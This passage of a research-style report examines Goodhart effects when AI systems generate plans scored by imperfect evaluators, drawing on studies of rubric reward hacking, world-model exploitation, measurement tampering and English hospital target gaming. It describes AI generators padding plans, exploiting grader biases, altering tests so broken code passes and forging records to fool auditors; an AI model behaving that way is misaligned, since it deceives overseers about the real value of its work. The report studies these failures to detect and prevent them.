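To put numbers on it, measure U and V in standard deviations from the average plan, let their correlation be 0.8, and rule out every plan for which U² + V² exceeds 9. This removes fewer than 3 percent of plans and lowers the correlation only to about 0.77. Without the circle, plans with score U would be worth 0.8U on average. With it, no plan with score U can be worth more than √(9 − U²), and this ceiling falls as the score rises. The two meet when

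U = 3 / √(1 + 0.8²) ≈ 2.34

Beyond that point, the plans that the correlation would lead the authority to expect mostly don't exist. At the highest possible score, U = 3, the only plan left has V = 0. Numerical integration gives these averages for the highest-scoring plan:

| Plans scored | Winner's score (U) | Winner's value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
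| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The authority does better choosing from a hundred plans than from ten, but does worse as the number grows further. Without the circle, the winner among ten thousand plans would be worth about 3.1. The decline doesn't require the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, because the circle limits the score, the value and the error.

As with the rare misread plans, a test on a random sample would give almost no warning, because the correlation would look the same as for an evaluator with which more selection keeps helping. The two cases differ in which plans are possible, and nobody knows the shape of that set for real hospital plans. Assuming a circle makes the calculations easy, but it also makes the failure rather mild. Other shapes can do more damage, whereas with a circle even unlimited selection only wastes the authority's effort, because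 V = 0 is the value of an average plan.

### What the score leaves out

Limited resources are one reason to expect such a boundary. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives an AI agent an objective that mentions only some of them. All the attributes depend on the same limited resources, so past a certain point the agent can raise one only by lowering another.

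Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. If no attribute can go below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. The state that maximizes the objective has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same happened whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

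They prove that if the optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could raise its objective by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources on one the objective includes, so the optimization would not yet have settled.

This result alone does not show that the outcome is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it may not even be suboptimal. The omitted attributes might matter little, or their lowest values might be tolerable. Their main theorem therefore adds two conditions. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Then optimizing any fixed incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided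 the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The conditions are plausible wherever each further improvement in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last.

Suppose the authority's rubric has ten requirements, and none of them mentions whether nurses stay in their jobs. The early gains come from removing waste, such as duplicate forms, and don't harm the nurses. Once the waste is gone, the highest-scoring plans shorten waits by lengthening shifts, which makes nurses resign but doesn't lower the plans' scores.

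The theorem describes what eventually happens to an agent that optimizes without limit. A language model that writes a hundred plans is far from that. Most of its plans will resemble plans people have written, and people rarely propose twenty-hour shifts, even when nobody has told them not to. But this protection comes from the model's tendency to write familiar plans, not from the score, and training the model on the score can weaken that tendency.

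*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to highly capable agents whose objectives depend only on outcomes. It compares an agent that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes with a very capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective. The first, such as a robot with an untrained neural network, falls over and does little harm. The second might rearrange the whole world to suit that objective. The paper proves that, under its conditions, a capable agent with a fixed objective produces catastrophic outcomes unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

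This is the same rise and fall as in the table, but the fall is much deeper. The model assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the exact best policy for its objective, so it describes extreme optimization pressure. Marklund and colleagues note that most of the exploited objectives in earlier literature did no serious damage.

### Research plans graded by a copy of their generator

Goel and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence for written plans. They had a language model write a research goal and a rubric from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. A frozen copy of their generator, Qwen-3-30B, then graded the generator's plans as it trained. The copy could grade usefully because it saw the rubric and a reference solution, and checking a plan against these is easier than writing one without them.

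In early runs the plans grew much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on more requirements, and language-model graders also tend to favour length. Goel and colleagues therefore capped the final plan at 750 words and deducted a full point, the entire range of the rubric score, from any plan that exceeded it. The generator could still reason at any length beforehand. Goel and colleagues also found that smaller graders were too lenient, so they instructed the frozen copy to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it.

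As a check, a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, graded plans on the same rubrics without contributing to the training signal. The overall marks the frozen copy gave kept rising throughout training. Claude-4-Sonnet's marks also rose at first, but began to diverge from the frozen copy's at about step 120.

The marks on individual guidelines show some of what went wrong. Vagueness was the most common fault at the start, and both graders' marks showed the plans becoming more specific. After about step 140, only the frozen copy's marks showed further improvement. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect may have led the frozen copy to grade them too favourably. On cost and effort, the frozen copy's marks implied that the plans were becoming more efficient, while Claude-4-Sonnet's implied that they were becoming less efficient.

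Goel and colleagues kept the generator from step 100 and asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with the original model's. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals.

| What the experts compared | Share preferring the trained generator's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
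| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless steps | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed on which plan was better, the trained generator's plan won 31 times and lost twice. The average rating rose more modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Training against an imperfect evaluator clearly improved these plans, so optimizing a flawed score is not always futile.

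The low figure for feasibility is the most revealing, because the experts judged plans from before the graders' overall marks diverged. An authority that stopped training at that point would already get plans with more needless steps, and gains on everything else would hide them. This resembles the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Goel and colleagues did tell the frozen copy to check for needless cost, but it was bad at recognising it, so in practice cost barely affected the marks.

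The evidence for the decline after step 120 is weaker than the evidence for the improvement before it. Experts provided the independent check, but none of them read the later plans, so the only sign that those plans were worse than their marks comes from Claude-4-Sonnet. That model was also used to help choose the stopping point, so it was no longer a fully held-out evaluator.

Language-model graders also agreed only weakly with the experts. Goel and colleagues compared the majority vote of three leading models with the experts' consensus and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They conclude that automated grades are noisy for individual plans but informative in aggregate. Such grades may be good enough for training, which averages over thousands of plans, but too noisy for the health authority, which wants to pick one.

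One result seems to be evidence against keeping plans familiar. In a smaller experiment, Goel and colleagues used the 30B model as the grader for a model about an eighth its size, which they trained with and without a KL penalty. Claude-4-Sonnet counted 12.0 percent of requirements as satisfied before training, 23.3 percent after training with the penalty and 29.7 percent after training without it. The researchers inspected the plans by eye and found no noticeable exploitation of the grader.

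A penalty that keeps a generator close to its old plans also makes it harder to correct their faults, and a generator that satisfies 12 percent of requirements has many. Unfamiliar plans are a warning sign only where the evaluator becomes unreliable, and this generator may not have reached that point. The same experiment shows how much the content of the score matters. The figure was 20.9 percent when the grader lacked the goal-specific rubric and 19.8 percent when it lacked the general guidelines.

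*Rubric Dropout* (2026) builds on the comparison between a training grader and a stronger one by grading each generator with both every twenty training steps, and tracking the share of requirements that the training grader accepts and the stronger one rejects. It argues that a fixed bias would only shift a grader's scores by a constant, so it can't explain why one grader's scores rise while the other's fall. This is true if the grader is equally lenient with every plan, but the effect of a constant preference for detail grows as plans become more detailed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for this by writing the score as true quality, plus a bias that depends on the text, plus noise. It defines reward hacking as the case where training increases the bias term without improving true quality.

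*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single stronger grader with a panel of three, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and takes their unanimous judgement on each requirement. Because the panel uses the same rubrics as the training grader, any difference between their judgements is due to faults in the training grader. For the same reason, neither this check nor Goel and colleagues' can detect a fault in the rubric.

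*RubricArmor* (2026) treats this as the neglected part of the problem and tries to repair rubrics before training starts. It summarizes the 2026 literature as showing that generators learn to satisfy the literal wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers gets worse. That is consistent with the divergence after step 120, but it doesn't show which effect caused it. Training moved Goel and colleagues' plans away from the ones their grader could judge, which is extremal Goodhart. It also gave the generator feedback on what that grader rewards, which makes adversarial Goodhart possible.

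### Planners that search a learned model of the world

Extremal Goodhart is easier to isolate when the planner is a simple search procedure that learns nothing about its evaluator. Many robots plan with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the result of a sequence of actions. The planner proposes many sequences, uses the world model to predict the result of each, and keeps the ones whose predicted results are closest to the goal. It then proposes new sequences similar to those and repeats the process.

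A sequence can survive this process either because it would reach the goal or because the world model wrongly predicts that it would. *CriticJEPA* (2026) notes that optimizing actions against a learned model can favour unusual inputs on which the model's predictions are too optimistic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites work on the same problem from 1995 onwards, in which robot controllers optimized in simulation exploited differences between simulated and real physics.

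In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how plans can get worse as a single search continues. In one task, Wall, the planner must move from one room to another through a door. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and samples again around those, for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the real simulator. The plan succeeded on 56 percent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The plan at round 30 failed on 52 percent of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

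They call the failed plans "adversarial", by analogy with images that fool a classifier. But no agent with a different goal is involved, so in this report's terms the effect is extremal.

Forbidding unusual actions helps on some tasks but not others. When Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data, success on the Wall task rose from 39 to 52 percent. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, where only 3 percent of actions had been out of range, it fell from 64 to 61 percent. The failing plans in that task mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the world model mispredicted. A hospital plan can go wrong in the same way. Shorter shifts, a new triage desk and a cut in agency staff may each be familiar, even if no hospital has tried all three in the same month.

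Another approach, rejecting plans whose predicted results look strange, failed almost completely. For each plan, Tian and colleagues measured how far the predicted final state lay from the nearest example in the training data. On Wall, this distance distinguished failing plans from successful ones no better than chance. The search had already selected for predicted final states that resembled the goal, so those of bad plans were as realistic as those of good ones.

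Checking each plan against its own prediction did help. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer, from two successive predicted states, the sum of the actions between them. The planner then penalized plans whose actual actions did not match. Success on Wall rose from 39 to 76 percent. Part of the original problem was an error in the training data, where recorded positions did not match the camera images. A world model retrained on corrected positions reached 82 percent.

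The problem is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent of them, including two combinations where it failed on none.

Other studies found little sign of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a task where a two-link pendulum must swing upright, and found only small differences. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether a planner that follows gradients would exploit its model more than one that only samples. All its planners overestimated how well their plans would work, but by nearly the same amount, and it found no evidence that adding gradients to sampling increased exploitation.

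*Dream-MPC* suggests that its planner did well because it looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan after every step. Longer plans accumulate more error. If each predicted step adds a small error, the predicted state is off by about t such errors after t steps, and the error in the total return grows with the square of the plan's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound of this form. The health authority can neither plan a short way ahead nor replan after each step, because it has to approve a year of rotas before it sees the first result.

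Replanning doesn't help if the score itself is wrong. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) gave simulated robots a perfect model of their world and a scorer that had learned from people's comparisons of short clips. The planner started from a policy that imitated successful demonstrations and searched for improvements at every step. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers had labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing which was better, and he agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the pairs he gave an answer for. The drawer opened in all 10 runs of the imitating policy without search and in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but in none of the 20 runs with harder search.

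When the planner searched with the true reward instead, its return on this task rose from 898 to 1,090, so the search itself was not harmful. On a simulated running robot, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980 with the true reward but lowered it from 480 to 262 with a scorer trained on crowd workers' labels. A hopping robot did worse under harder search even with the true reward, because it tended to fall over, so the scorer caused only part of the decline there.

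Bakshi and Bose also prove how badly selection can go in the worst case. Take N plans, and let σ be the standard deviation of the scoring error across them. If the planner picks the single highest-scoring plan, its true advantage over the average plan can fall short of its apparent advantage by as much as

σ √(N − 1)

The worst case occurs when nearly all the error falls on the winner. Suppose σ is half the standard deviation of the scores. The best of a hundred plans then scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but the possible shortfall is about 5, so the evaluator cannot guarantee that the winner is even as good as the average plan. Asking for more plans makes this worse, because the top score's lead grows very slowly with N while the possible shortfall grows with √N. Independent noise, as in the earlier examples, does far less harm. The bound matters for extremal Goodhart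 because selecting for high scores favors plans with large errors.

A related result shows that as the planner puts more weight on high-scoring plans, the average true return of the plans it favours rises for exactly as long as score and true return are positively correlated among those plans, and falls once that correlation turns negative. In the example with the circle, this happens near the edge, even though the correlation across all plans stays at 0.77. The robot experiments showed the same contrast. The scorers predicted between 75 and 97 percent of held-out labels correctly, yet harder search cut the true return by as much as 76 percent.

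More labels helped in one task but not in another. In the drawer task, harder search lowered the true return with 500 labelled pairs from a simulated teacher, but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000 pairs. In a task where the arm had to slide a plate, harder search cut the return from 977 to 319 even with 2,000 pairs. Bakshi and Bose show that the number of labels a planner needs depends on how much more its proposals vary than the labelled examples. The health authority is therefore likely to learn more if its experts review the plans its search ranks highest than if they spend the same time on a random sample.

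## Plans that move the indicator but not the outcome

An evaluator can predict a plan's effects perfectly and still pick a plan that helps nobody. Suppose the health authority's evaluator always correctly predicts the recorded waiting time under each plan and scores the plan on that prediction. It would give high scores to the plan for a greeter at the door, and to a plan that starts the waiting clock when a nurse first speaks to the patient instead of when the patient walks in. Scoring either plan again would not reveal this causal Goodhart effect, because the predictions are correct.

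### Two paths to a shorter recorded wait

A hospital can shorten its recorded waiting times by hiring more doctors, which also shortens patients' actual waits, or by starting the clock later, which does not. In past data, hiring more doctors explains nearly all the differences in recorded waits between hospitals, so a short recorded wait is good evidence of prompt care until someone starts the clock later.

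Suppose patients at the region's average hospital really wait 180 minutes, but the clock starts 20 minutes after they arrive, so the hospital records 160. Real waits vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and the clock's delay varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. The shrinkage formula for noisy scores then gives 30²/(30² + 10²) = 0.9, so a hospital that records 40 minutes less than average has real waits about 36 minutes shorter. Each minute of real waiting that patients avoid is worth one point.

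| | Recorded wait | Real wait | Outcome value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hospital today | 160 | 180 | 0 |
| Hospitals that already record 120 minutes | 120 | 144 | 36 |
| Average hospital after hiring doctors | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| Average hospital after starting the clock 40 minutes later | 120 | 180 | 0 |

An evaluator that learned from past records would expect 36 points from either plan, because E[V | indicator = 120], the average value among hospitals that recorded 120 minutes, is 36. The authority needs E[V | do(plan)], the average value if it carries out the plan, which is 40 for hiring doctors and 0 for starting the clock later. The *do*, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an action as opposed to an observation.

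The later clock would also make the indicator less reliable for everyone else. If half the region's hospitals adopted it, the best linear forecast for a recorded lead of 40 minutes would be a real lead of 26 minutes, down from 36.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two other places where an intervention can break the link between the indicator and the outcome. One is an intermediate step between them. If the clock stops when patients leave the department, prompt treatment normally stops it early, but so does wheeling untreated patients into a corridor. The other is a shared cause, such as staffing. Suppose staffing explains two-thirds of the variance in real waits, and the authority gives every hospital the same staff. A recorded lead of 40 minutes would then correspond to a real lead of only 30 minutes, because a larger share of the remaining variation comes from the clocks. Patients may be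 much better off under this plan, but the recorded wait becomes a poorer guide to what the authority should do next.

This can happen even when the planner correctly understood how things worked beforehand. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, then builds so many in one area that they change the wind.

### Ambulances outside English hospitals

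In the early 2000s the government set English hospitals a target of admitting, transferring or discharging virtually every emergency patient within four hours of arrival. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, cite official figures in which the share of patients staying longer than four hours fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. Citing a 2003 report by the Commission for Health Improvement, an official inspectorate, they also report that some hospitals kept patients queueing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, apparently to delay the start of the measured wait. As well as hiding delay, the practice may have done harm by keeping ambulances from other seriously ill people.

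Others made the same charge. The BBC's *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?* lists queueing ambulances "to stop the clock starting" as one of the two most common ways to game the system. A trade union told Hospital Healthcare that "patient stacking" was done to meet the targets. The same article cites a newspaper investigation that found waits of up to five hours in ambulances. Fox's (2003) parliamentary motion, *Ambulance Waits At Accident And Emergency Departments*, alleged that the target had led managers to delay taking over patients. The motion is a political accusation, and none of its 37 signatories belonged to the governing party.

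A hospital that followed the counting rules could gain at most 15 minutes on the four-hour limit by keeping patients in ambulances outside, however long they waited. Hansard (2002), the parliamentary record, contains a ministerial answer from two months before Fox's motion, which said that a patient counted as having arrived after 15 minutes even if the hospital had not yet taken over their care. NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2019) has the same rule.

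Fifteen minutes could still matter for patients close to the limit, and Bevan and Hood cite a study in which the distribution of waiting times peaked at four hours. Hospitals may also have ignored the rule. The government could hardly have known, since a minister conceded in Hansard (2003) that its figures on handover delays were unvalidated, incomplete and of poor quality. A queue of ambulances doesn't prove manipulation, because a full department produces one too. Queues have persisted, and the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Delayed Hospital Handovers and Clinical Assessment of Patients Waiting in Ambulances* (2025) was still setting standards for them two decades later. Some hospitals probably did hold ambulances to protect their figures, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that the official clock missed hours of waiting across the country as a result.

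Bevan and Hood have firmer evidence about another time target, which required ambulance services to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes, and the distribution of times in such cases spiked at exactly eight minutes. In a hospital eye department, managers met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

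Real improvement and manipulation can occur together. In 2004/05 the official figure for patients seen within four hours was 96 percent, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had been. Faulty clocks, faulty memories or a skewed sample could each explain part of the gap. The BBC still judged that patients waited much less than before the target, and the National Audit Office found that shorter stays had raised patient satisfaction. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported gain was genuine. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019), which concerns a similar six-hour limit, calls the gaming in England well documented, but evidence that gaming occurred does not establish how much of the improvement it accounts for.

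The 2019 definitions are also meant to prevent hospitals from stopping the clock early. Bevan and Hood report that hospitals facing a separate 12-hour limit had turned trolleys into "beds" by putting them in hallways. Under the 2019 rules, a trolley, bed or chair in a corridor doesn't count as admission, and a ward must have hot meals and washing facilities and must not be a public thoroughfare. It is harder to write rules for plans such as sending patients straight to a same-day emergency care unit, where they never enter the count. That may be the fastest route to treatment or merely a way to improve the figures, and the recorded wait is the same either way.

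The English cases are adversarial as well as causal, because the managers had careers at stake. A plan generator with no stake in the figures could propose the same actions only because they lower the recorded wait.

### Choosing a plan is sampling, but carrying it out is not

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant claims that causal Goodhart disappears if one only samples cases with a high proxy value, without acting to raise it. His example is choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs, since the choice doesn't alter how well any algorithm performs. The claim also holds for hospitals. If the authority looks for a well-run hospital to learn from and picks one that records a wait of 120 minutes, the choice doesn't change any recorded wait, and the authority can expect the real wait there to be 144 minutes.

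Choosing the best of a hundred plans is also sampling, but that protects the authority only until it carries out the chosen plan, because every plan is a proposal to intervene. Suppose one plan in a hundred changes how the wait is timed, which cuts the recorded wait by 40 minutes and leaves the real wait unchanged. The others cut both waits by 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The evaluator predicts every recorded wait correctly, and the authority carries out the plan with the lowest one. The real wait falls by about 16 minutes on average if the authority chooses from ten plans, 8 if it chooses from a hundred and practically nothing if it chooses from a thousand, because a larger set is more likely to include a plan that only changes the timing, and the authority always chooses such a plan when there is one.

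Features of a plan's text, such as its length, can correlate with quality without causing it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suppose that longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model trained on such answers may learn to reward length itself. Gao and colleagues expected causal effects of this kind to look like regressional ones in their data.

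In best-of-n selection, choosing the longest plan is a regressional problem. Suppose a plan's value is its informativeness, with a standard deviation of 1, and its length is informativeness plus independent padding with the same standard deviation. The longest of a hundred plans then has an average value of 1.77, the same as the winner under equally noisy scores. The selector didn't lengthen any of the plans, so length is still evidence of informativeness, and padding acts as noise. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise class an overlooked shared cause as a regressional or extremal problem when there is selection without intervention. They add that the indicator and the outcome are no longer correlated once the shared cause is fixed. For example, if all hundred plans were equally informative, the longest would just be the one with the most padding.

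Now suppose the authority asks the generator to make an average plan as long as that winner, and the generator does so by adding filler. The longer plan is no more valuable than the original. Training on the score can have a similar effect, because it rewards whatever makes plans longer, and filler is easier to produce than information. Plans grew much longer in Goel and colleagues' early training runs, before the researchers capped the length. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had seen optimized generators write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

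Gao and colleagues' view is therefore reasonable for selection but doubtful for training, and they did not measure causal effects separately from regressional ones. A direct test would add filler to a finished plan and score it again. If the score rises, the evaluator is rewarding length itself. Their experiments also could not reveal manipulation of the world, because nobody carried out the answers and there was no real-world indicator to manipulate. Even the second, larger reward model that stood in for the truth judged only the text of an answer.

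Garrabrant also claims that AI systems acting in the world can easily avoid causal errors. This is plausible for a system that aims at the outcome. A planner that aims to have patients seen sooner, and understands how the clock works, will not expect starting it later to help them. But a planner that aims to reduce the recorded wait makes no causal error when it starts the clock later, because it correctly predicts that the recorded wait will fall. The better it understands hospitals, the more such plans it can find, so causal knowledge helps only if the score depends on the outcome.

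The same is true of his suggested safeguard, checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on the proxy. The recorded wait is an effect of prompt care, never a cause, so the plan to hire doctors would fail the check along with the plan to move the clock. The authority has to determine whether each plan shortens the recorded wait by making care prompter or only by changing how the wait is recorded.

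Doctors have also made this mistake with a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for patients' health in a trial. Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress such beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo in survivors whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced. According to the trial's 1991 report, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died during an average follow-up of ten months, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they also affected survival in another way, probably by provoking fatal rhythms. Only a trial that randomly assigned the drugs could estimate E[V | do(drug)], and the health authority has no such trial for its plans.

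### Plans judged by predicted camera images

A person who reads the clock plan can see what is wrong with it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, considers a harder case, where nobody can follow the plan. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The system uses a model to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and searches for sequences whose predicted images look good to people. One plan stops a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and leaves something that looks like the diamond in front of the camera. Both plans lead to the same predicted images, so people who judge by the images will approve both.

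But the predictor may contain the missing information. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, it probably has to represent the object in front of the lens. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore ask how to train a *reporter*, a second component that answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state.

Two different reporters would do equally well in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes the distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. People can label only the cases they understand, and in those cases the two reporters give the same answers. Their answers differ when the camera misleads people, which is when the authority most needs the truth and has no labels.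 More labelled examples of the easy kind would not help it determine which reporter it had trained.

In the hospital example, a simulator might predict the recorded wait, the ambulance log and next year's patient survey from a plan of ten thousand small changes to rotas and software. All three might look excellent because patients are seen sooner, or because some combination of the changes starts the waiting-time clock late, relabels entries in the log and sends the survey to the wrong people. The authority could read the whole plan and still not know which explanation is correct.

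### Experiments on measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces language-model tests for measurement tampering, which it defines as manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. For example, a programming system might alter the tests for its code so that they pass even though the code is still broken.

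One of their four datasets is a small-scale version of the vault. Each example is a short program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the shine of the contents, their hardness and whether the word "Diamond" appears in the printed list. In a successful deception, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock of equal hardness, and the protector's code has already set the other two readings.

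Another dataset is closer to the health authority's situation. GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI must earn a set profit by a deadline and describes its plan. GPT-4 also predicted what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions, and these predictions serve as the three measurements. In some stories the AI plans to earn the money, and in others it plans to forge the website and the records. The detector has to distinguish plans that would meet the target from plans that would only satisfy the auditor.

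In training, the detector gets a set of simple, trusted examples in which the measurements match the truth, and a larger untrusted set in which they sometimes do not. It never gets the true answers themselves. The obvious method, training a classifier on the trusted examples to recognise real profits, either failed on the stories or tended to rank the fakes above the real successes.

The best method for the stories used failed deceptions to detect successful ones. Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the three measurements. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations to separate examples where the measurements disagreed from examples where they agreed. Disagreement suggests a failed forgery, as when a website shows the money but the bank denies having it. If successful forgeries produce similar activations, the probe should flag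 them even though all three measurements agree. The authority could do something similar with past reforms after which the recorded wait improved but the ambulance log did not.

This probe clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories but was far from perfect. A classifier trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the stories contained enough information to tell real profits from fake ones. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. On a dataset of computer functions that pass their tests but may be wrong, no method did much better than the baselines. Roger and colleagues note that this dataset contains no strong evidence of failed tampering, and that the models predicted even the measurements poorly.

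These results provide little evidence about how often a real planner would tamper. Roger and colleagues wrote the deceptions into the data by hand or had GPT-4 write them, instead of training a system until it tampered by itself. The model that read the stories had only 1.4 billion parameters. No one carried out the profit plans, so the "truth" about each one was GPT-4's answer to whether the money would really be in the account. The detectors may therefore have learned what GPT-4 considers a fake, which is easier than predicting what would happen at an actual bank.

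*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a more recent method for using what a model knows without looking inside it. The paper cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that probes can recover truth-related information from their activations. Its method is to train a model under evaluators of different strengths, tell it each time how strong the evaluator is, and then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator, one that nothing could fool, would approve. For the hospital, the weakest evaluator might check only the recorded wait, and a stronger one might also check the ambulance log. The model would have to infer from these what the ideal evaluator would approve. It might instead learn to satisfy an evaluator with one more measurement than the strongest it was trained under, and the authority would need to know the real waits to tell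 the difference.

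## Plan generators that learn what their evaluator rewards

In an earlier example, one plan in a hundred changed how hospitals time the wait, and the authority picked such a plan whenever one was available. A generator that has learned how the authority scores plans can write that change into every plan. An effect is adversarial when the generator's output depends on information about the evaluator. In the extremal case, the generator would write the same plans for any evaluator, and only the selection favors the misjudged ones.

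What the generator learns has to concern the evaluator's mistakes. A generator that learns from its scores to include a realistic budget has also adapted to its evaluator, but that adaptation improves its plans. One way to distinguish the two kinds of learning is to use two evaluators that assess plans by the same patient outcome but make different errors. One might overrate plans that contain the phrase "whole-system approach", and the other might overrate plans with long timetables. If the generator writes different plans for the two evaluators, it is responding to their errors, because they differ in no other way.

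Replacing one judge with the other also distinguishes three grades of exploitation:

| Grade | What the generator has picked up about the judge | What happens when the authority replaces the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search | Nothing, since the judge only chooses among finished plans | The generator writes the same plans, and a different one wins |
| Trained habit | Patterns that earned high scores in the past | The generator keeps writing for the old judge until it gets more training |
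| Reasoning about the grader | A belief about what this judge rewards, which it uses while writing | The plans change as soon as the belief does |

A search loop falls between blind search and training the generator. The generator stays the same, but each round of rewriting starts from plans the judge scored highly, so the features the judge rewards accumulate in the text.

The grades differ in how fast a rare exploit spreads. Suppose one plan in a thousand contains a phrase the judge favours. An authority that draws a hundred plans has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one with the phrase. If each round of training multiplies the odds that a plan contains the phrase by 1.5, about half of all plans contain it after 17 rounds and nearly all do after 30. A model that already predicts the judge will favour the phrase can use it in its first plan.

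### Whether the label requires intent

The usual examples of adversarial Goodhart involve someone who means to deceive. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of an aspiring basketball professional who lies about his height. A commenter on the forum post *New Paper Expanding on the Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a case closer to plan scoring, in which a funder favours grant proposals that promise practical applications and researchers write about applications while pursuing only theory. Gao and colleagues similarly define the adversarial effect as a trained model actively manipulating its reward model. In 2022 they considered their models too weak to do this, and warned that their measured curves might no longer hold once models could.

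Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model that shows how much an agent can achieve just by choosing what to submit. Suppose a consultant who sells triage software writes plans for the authority. The judge's score is the plan's value plus an error X, and S is how much of the software a plan contains compared with the average plan. Both vary independently and symmetrically around zero. The consultant knows which plans the judge overrates, and submits only those for which

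S · X

is large and positive. The product is positive when S and X are both positive or both negative. The submitted plans therefore include overrated ones with a lot of software and underrated ones with very little, and on average they contain no more software than usual. A check of that average would find nothing wrong. But the authority keeps the plans with high scores, which are mostly the overrated ones, and every overrated plan in the pile contains more software than average.

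The consultant had their own goal from the start. Manheim and Garrabrant contrast this with "cobra effects", in which the regulator creates the conflict by rewarding the measure. The name comes from a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Training a generator on a judge's scores is more like a cobra effect, since a newly built generator has no product to sell and the training itself ties its output to the scores.

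Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also drops the requirement that the optimizer understand the flaw. Keeping whatever scores highly can be enough to make plans that benefit from an evaluator's mistake common, even if nothing in the system represents the mistake. This seems right to me, at least for deciding when the label applies, because intent is hard to establish in a language model and the authority gets the same bad plan either way.

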